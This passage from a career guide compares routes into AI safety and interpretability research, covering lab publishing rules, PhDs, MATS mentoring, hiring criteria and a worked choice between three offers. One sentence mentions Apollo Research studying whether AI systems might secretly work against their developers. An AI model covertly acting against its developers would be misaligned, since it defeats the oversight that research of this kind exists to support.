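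Some readers of the Google DeepMind post thought its way of choosing problems was a mistake. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the most important discoveries come from curiosity, and that their discoverers could hardly have predicted their uses. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans that would work within ten years. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small, practical steps, and that not everyone thinks safety requires a deep theory of intelligence.

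Ngo's objection has some force against a whole field that adopts one method, but less against a single team inside a company about to release a model. Chughtai argues for independence but acknowledges that a good idea from outside may arrive too late to matter if very powerful AI is close.

### Publishing and talking to outsiders

Labs, and teams within them, differ a lot in what they let researchers say. When Chughtai wrote in early 2025, Anthropic's interpretability team generally didn't discuss unpublished research or collaborate with outsiders. Anthropic's alignment science team and Nanda's team at Google DeepMind did both more freely. Chughtai warns that publishing papers and releasing code is difficult at any lab, because the legal and communications staff are there to prevent bad outcomes rather than to enable good ones.

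In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules, including a six-month embargo on generative AI papers that it considered strategic. It still publishes safety work, such as the 2026 Gemini probes paper from Nanda's team, which includes the attacks that the probes missed. Anthropic has released code for several of its methods, and the Fellows project on the J-lens suggests that its interpretability team has become somewhat more open since Chughtai wrote.

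Private conversations with outsiders can be riskier than papers. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". As the Associated Press (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was how it was done. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

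Both accounts could be partly true, because a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something it ought to know. Without seeing the messages, outsiders can't judge whether the rule was reasonable or whether OpenAI applied it fairly. Someone considering a job that involves outside evaluators would be sensible to get written terms on what they may share and who has to approve it.

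Outside assessors face limits too. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems might secretly work against their developers, is sending six people to OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can at least say so.

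Universities have few rules like these, but Nanda thinks the pressure to publish in academia discourages researchers from admitting limitations. A reviewer can use the weaknesses that researchers admit as a reason to reject their paper. A lab researcher whose career depends less on conference acceptances can be more open about weaknesses. In a December 2025 post, for example, Nanda's team admitted "significant tactical errors" in the work on sparse autoencoders. One long-standing critic of the field thanked Nanda for the post, saying that most people change direction quietly.

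That is evidence for Nanda's point, but admitting that a research method disappointed does Google very little harm. A paper showing that Gemini is less safe than a competitor's model would be a much harder test of its willingness to publish, and an academic would be freer to publish one.

### Coming to agree with one's colleagues

A researcher may also stop wanting to say things the lab would rather not hear. Chughtai expects most people's views to drift towards the average of what they read and hear every day, often without their noticing. The typical lab employee may be less frightened of future systems than a newcomer, and more confident that the company will build them safely. Nanda admitted to 80,000 Hours that he feels this pull himself.

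The drift could be towards the truth, since people at a lab know things that outsiders don't. But this is harder to judge because much of a lab employee's pay may be in shares, which gives them a stake in the company's success. Chughtai worries less about this at Google, whose shares trade on the stock market, than at Anthropic and OpenAI, where he wrote that employees could only rarely sell theirs. Receiving shares in stages also gives employees a reason to stay longer. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to promise not to criticise it.

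Independent researchers avoid most of this, but some grants for safety research outside the labs come from the AI industry, as one reader of Chughtai's essay pointed out.

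## Mentorship, PhDs and getting hired

Nanda thinks the choice of supervisor matters more than any of these differences between employers. He argues that professors and industry managers vary so much that the gap between a good one and a bad one is usually larger than the gap between academia and industry.

He offers no measurements, but invented numbers show how this could be true. Suppose someone could score how much a newcomer learns in a year. Lab managers average 6 and professors 5, and within each group the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3. The probability that a random professor beats a random manager is then

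Φ((5 − 6) / (3√2)) ≈ 0.41

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A student who compares three professors and picks the best can expect a score of about 7.5, well above the average manager. This only works if she can tell which one is best. It also does nothing about limits that apply to a whole setting, since even a superb professor can't put her probe into Gemini.

### What a mentor adds

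When Nanda started supervising, he was surprised at how much difference a weekly check-in made. He takes on about eight MATS participants every six months and puts them into pairs, each of which works on one project and meets him for an hour and a half a week. He told 80,000 Hours that he often doesn't read their code and hopes it isn't full of bugs. He helps more by deciding which experiment to run next, spotting flaws in a result, and pressing people to drop a project that isn't working.

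These skills are slow to learn alone because the feedback comes late. A programmer finds out within minutes or hours whether her code works, but it can take months to find out whether a project was a good idea. Gleave, Ortega and McGowan make the same point in an essay defending PhDs, which mainly gives Adam Gleave's views. They say that testing an idea could easily take six months, while an experienced mentor should sense immediately how promising it is. Over five years, a researcher could finish ten such tests, or get a mentor's opinion about 250 times by asking every week.

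A mentor's opinion is weaker evidence than a test, and a student can pick up the mentor's mistakes. Gleave recommends learning to predict the judgments of several good researchers, and thinks students are making good progress once they often disagree with their own adviser. Nanda suggests that students write down what they expect the mentor to say before each meeting, then ask about anything that surprises them.

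Nanda says famous supervisors are often bad mentors. They have little time, and being a great researcher doesn't make someone patient or interested in other people's progress. He has heard of supervisors who delay their students' graduation to get more work out of them.

To check a supervisor or manager, Nanda suggests talking privately to their students or staff. He would ask how much time they get with that person, what they gain from it and what they would change. If the supervisor has a great reputation but the students say bad things, "it's a trap". Former students may be more open, since they have less to lose.

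Gleave would also talk to the students, but he worries less about a flawed adviser. He has seen many people with flawed advisers become good researchers, and points out that students also learn from postdocs, lab mates and peer reviewers. He admits that selective admissions may partly explain their success. Still, applicants have reason to consider the whole group, and a famous professor with an attentive postdoc may be a better choice than Nanda's warning suggests.

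### Whether to do a PhD

Nanda objects to PhDs mainly because they take four to six years, which someone could instead spend getting directly relevant experience at a lab. The pay is generally terrible, and the student may have to live somewhere she wouldn't have chosen. A bad supervisor can make the whole PhD miserable.

Nanda still thinks a PhD is right for some people. He advises treating it as a place to learn, so the graduation date has no special importance. He says students should look seriously at alternatives at least every six months, apply for some, and be willing to leave if one is better even after accounting for the downsides of switching.

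Nanda's example is Josh Engels, whose case is a poor argument against starting a PhD because the research he did as a student convinced Nanda to hire him. His case does support leaving one once a good offer arrives, though Nanda was judging an offer he had made himself.

Gleave thinks a PhD should be the default for people who want to become research leads, who come up with research ideas, choose the best and decide how to respond to the results. He thinks a lack of research leads is one of the main shortages in AI safety. A good programme surrounds a student with strong researchers and pays her for several years to try out her own ideas, whereas engineers at a lab usually carry out someone else's. He recommends an engineering job on a great team to anyone who mainly wants to be very good at running experiments, so he and Nanda disagree more about research leads than about everyone else.

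He also says most research leads at industry labs seem to have PhDs. That may be partly because few other routes existed when they trained.

Timing is a more serious problem for his case. Gleave estimates that becoming a research lead takes about five years, and accepts that this looks unattractive if you expect AI to transform the world within five. A reader replied that people who expect this within ten years should remember that it could also happen in one. Another suggested that a PhD might make someone's research three times as good, which could justify spending half as long on research.

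The two replies fit into one simple model. Suppose the chance that safety research can still make a difference halves every *h* years. A PhD lasts *d* years and multiplies the value of each later year's work by *q*. If the research during the PhD is worth nothing, the PhD pays off when

*q* > 2^(*d*/*h*)

For a five-year PhD, *q* must be above 1.4 if *h* is ten years, above 2 if it is five, and above 5.7 if it is two. Doing useful research during the PhD lowers these thresholds, but someone who expects very powerful AI in a couple of years would still need an extraordinary PhD to justify the wait.

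The forum post *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* is by someone who quit a PhD in AI safety in Germany. The writer thinks most academic papers achieve nothing in practice, partly because academics don't hear which problems are urgent inside companies. The writer also says that projects can go on for months without encouragement and that peer review is close to random. The writer was unhappy and unproductive by the end, and thinks many more students should quit.

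One complaint in the post is that students may meet their supervisor only once a week. Nanda's MATS participants get no more meetings than that and often do well, so infrequent meetings can't be the whole problem. The writer also mentions supervisors who aren't experts in the student's area, which sounds more damaging.

The post gives good reasons for doing a PhD. A PhD lets people practise judging ideas, and many programmes are easier to get into than a safety organisation. A safety-minded student may also take a place that would have gone to someone with no interest in safety, whereas a safety organisation would have hired another safety researcher anyway. One reader added that a PhD is the easiest source of research funding for people who don't already have one.

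### What labs hire for

Nanda says labs care most about proven research ability and engineering skill. The best evidence of research ability is finished, public research. He calls a paper a "portable credential" because good work counts whether its author was at a prestigious university or working alone. A well-known university still helps, since busy people use it to decide whose work to read. Independent researchers must work harder to get noticed, and he suggests telling people at a lab about relevant work or meeting them at conferences.

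Hiring managers look for evidence that is hard to fake. Nanda finds most references nearly useless, especially American ones, because the custom is to exaggerate. A reference from someone the manager knows and trusts is much more valuable. One advantage of MATS is that its mentors often know the people who are hiring. He also says participants who are completely new to interpretability can often publish a paper at a top conference within a few months.

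Engineering is harder to learn outside a company. Students and independent researchers can often get by with short, hacky programs, but at a frontier lab they would have to work in a codebase that hundreds of people are changing and that nobody can keep entirely in their head. Nanda says a lack of this skill is one of the most common reasons his team turns down promising researchers. A fantastic researcher can make up for the lack, but he knows of no good way to acquire the skill except by working in large codebases.

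Recent job adverts fit this account fairly well. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) lists interpretability among the safety team's hiring priorities and doesn't require a PhD. The minimum is a bachelor's degree or equivalent practical experience, plus three years of software development, machine learning engineering or machine learning research. A PhD student could meet the three-year requirement through research alone, while someone who has just finished a degree and MATS might not.

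Other teams require more experience. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Responsibility Engineering, DeepMind* (2026) requires at least eight years of experience in machine learning engineering or large-scale software. Google DeepMind's *Senior Research Scientist, Frontier AI, DeepMind* (2026) accepts practical experience instead of a PhD but requires two years of leading a research agenda.

### Whether engineering skill will last

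In July 2025, Nanda predicted that the ability to work in large codebases would be much harder to automate than simple coding and stay useful for substantially longer. AI has improved a lot since then. METR measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long the same tasks take people. On METR's original chart, that length doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

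METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly assigned them Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours of their own work. That is a big gain between models, but a single script is much easier to understand than Google's codebase.

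Models do less well on companies' everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with extrapolations from METR's chart. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

Judgment is also improving more slowly than coding. METR's staff found that none of the evaluations AI models designed were useful, according to Newsroom America. Still, the newest models are "borderline above the bar" on this task, while those of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

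Nanda's forecast has been right so far, though the job is changing. In another 2026 advert, for an engineer to defend its models against misuse, DeepMind lists experience of using AI coding agents "with strong architectural judgment". The company still wants people who understand how a large system fits together, but now it also wants them to direct agents. An advert shows only what a manager wants today, though, and someone who starts learning this skill now might need three years to become good at it. It would be risky to take a job just to learn it.

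### What Nanda's mentoring record can show

Wiblin said that seven of the 50 or so people Nanda had mentored by mid-2025 were doing important work at frontier AI companies, and that several others had important government or regulatory roles. Seven out of 50 is 14%, but this isn't a success rate, because some were still in the programme and others may never have wanted a job at a lab.

The record also can't show that MATS is better than a PhD or a job. Nanda chooses people who can already work fairly well on their own, and some have already done a year or more of interpretability research, so they might have done just as well elsewhere. He also hires for one of those companies, and one of his former participants, Arthur Conmy, runs the applied interpretability work on his team.

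A fair test would need a comparison group, such as applicants who narrowly missed a place. Nobody has published such a comparison for Nanda's participants. Gleave's claim that PhDs have a better track record than most alternatives has the same problem, since universities also select their students.

### Choosing between three offers

A computer science graduate who has finished one small interpretability project might have three offers. The first is a PhD with a famous professor who sees each student for half an hour a month. The second is an engineering job at a frontier lab, on a fixed agenda, with a manager who gives her an hour a week. The third is a twelve-week MATS place with a mentor who works as Nanda does, after which she would continue independently.

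Gleave thinks most people need at least an hour of mentoring every other week, or 26 hours a year. The professor would give her six hours a year and the manager nearly 50. MATS would give her 18 hours over three months, shared with a partner, and she would have to arrange any mentoring after that herself.

As it stands, the PhD is the worst of these offers. Before refusing it, she should ask the professor's students who actually supervises them. If a postdoc who knows interpretability meets them every week, the PhD becomes a serious option, particularly if she wants to lead her own research.

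The job would teach her to work in a large codebase, but an hour a week with the manager about deadlines won't teach her much about research. She should therefore ask his staff whether he explains his decisions and whether any of his engineers have moved into research. If she might want a PhD later, she should also keep her spending low, because Gleave warns that the pay cut from starting one will feel massive.

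MATS would give her the most concentrated research training and, if it went well, a paper and a reference that labs trust. The independent work afterwards is the weak part. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* calls this path very risky and says most people on it struggle. Gleave thinks working without a mentor may be less of a problem in interpretability than in other fields because experiments give quick results. He would still ask whether she has worked well alone before, and who would give her feedback.

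If the lab or the university will hold its offer for a few months, she should do MATS first. She would find out whether she is good at the research and lose very little time. If neither will wait, she should take the job, provided the manager's staff speak well of him. If they don't, MATS is the better choice, but she should start applying for jobs before it ends and have enough savings to cover the search.
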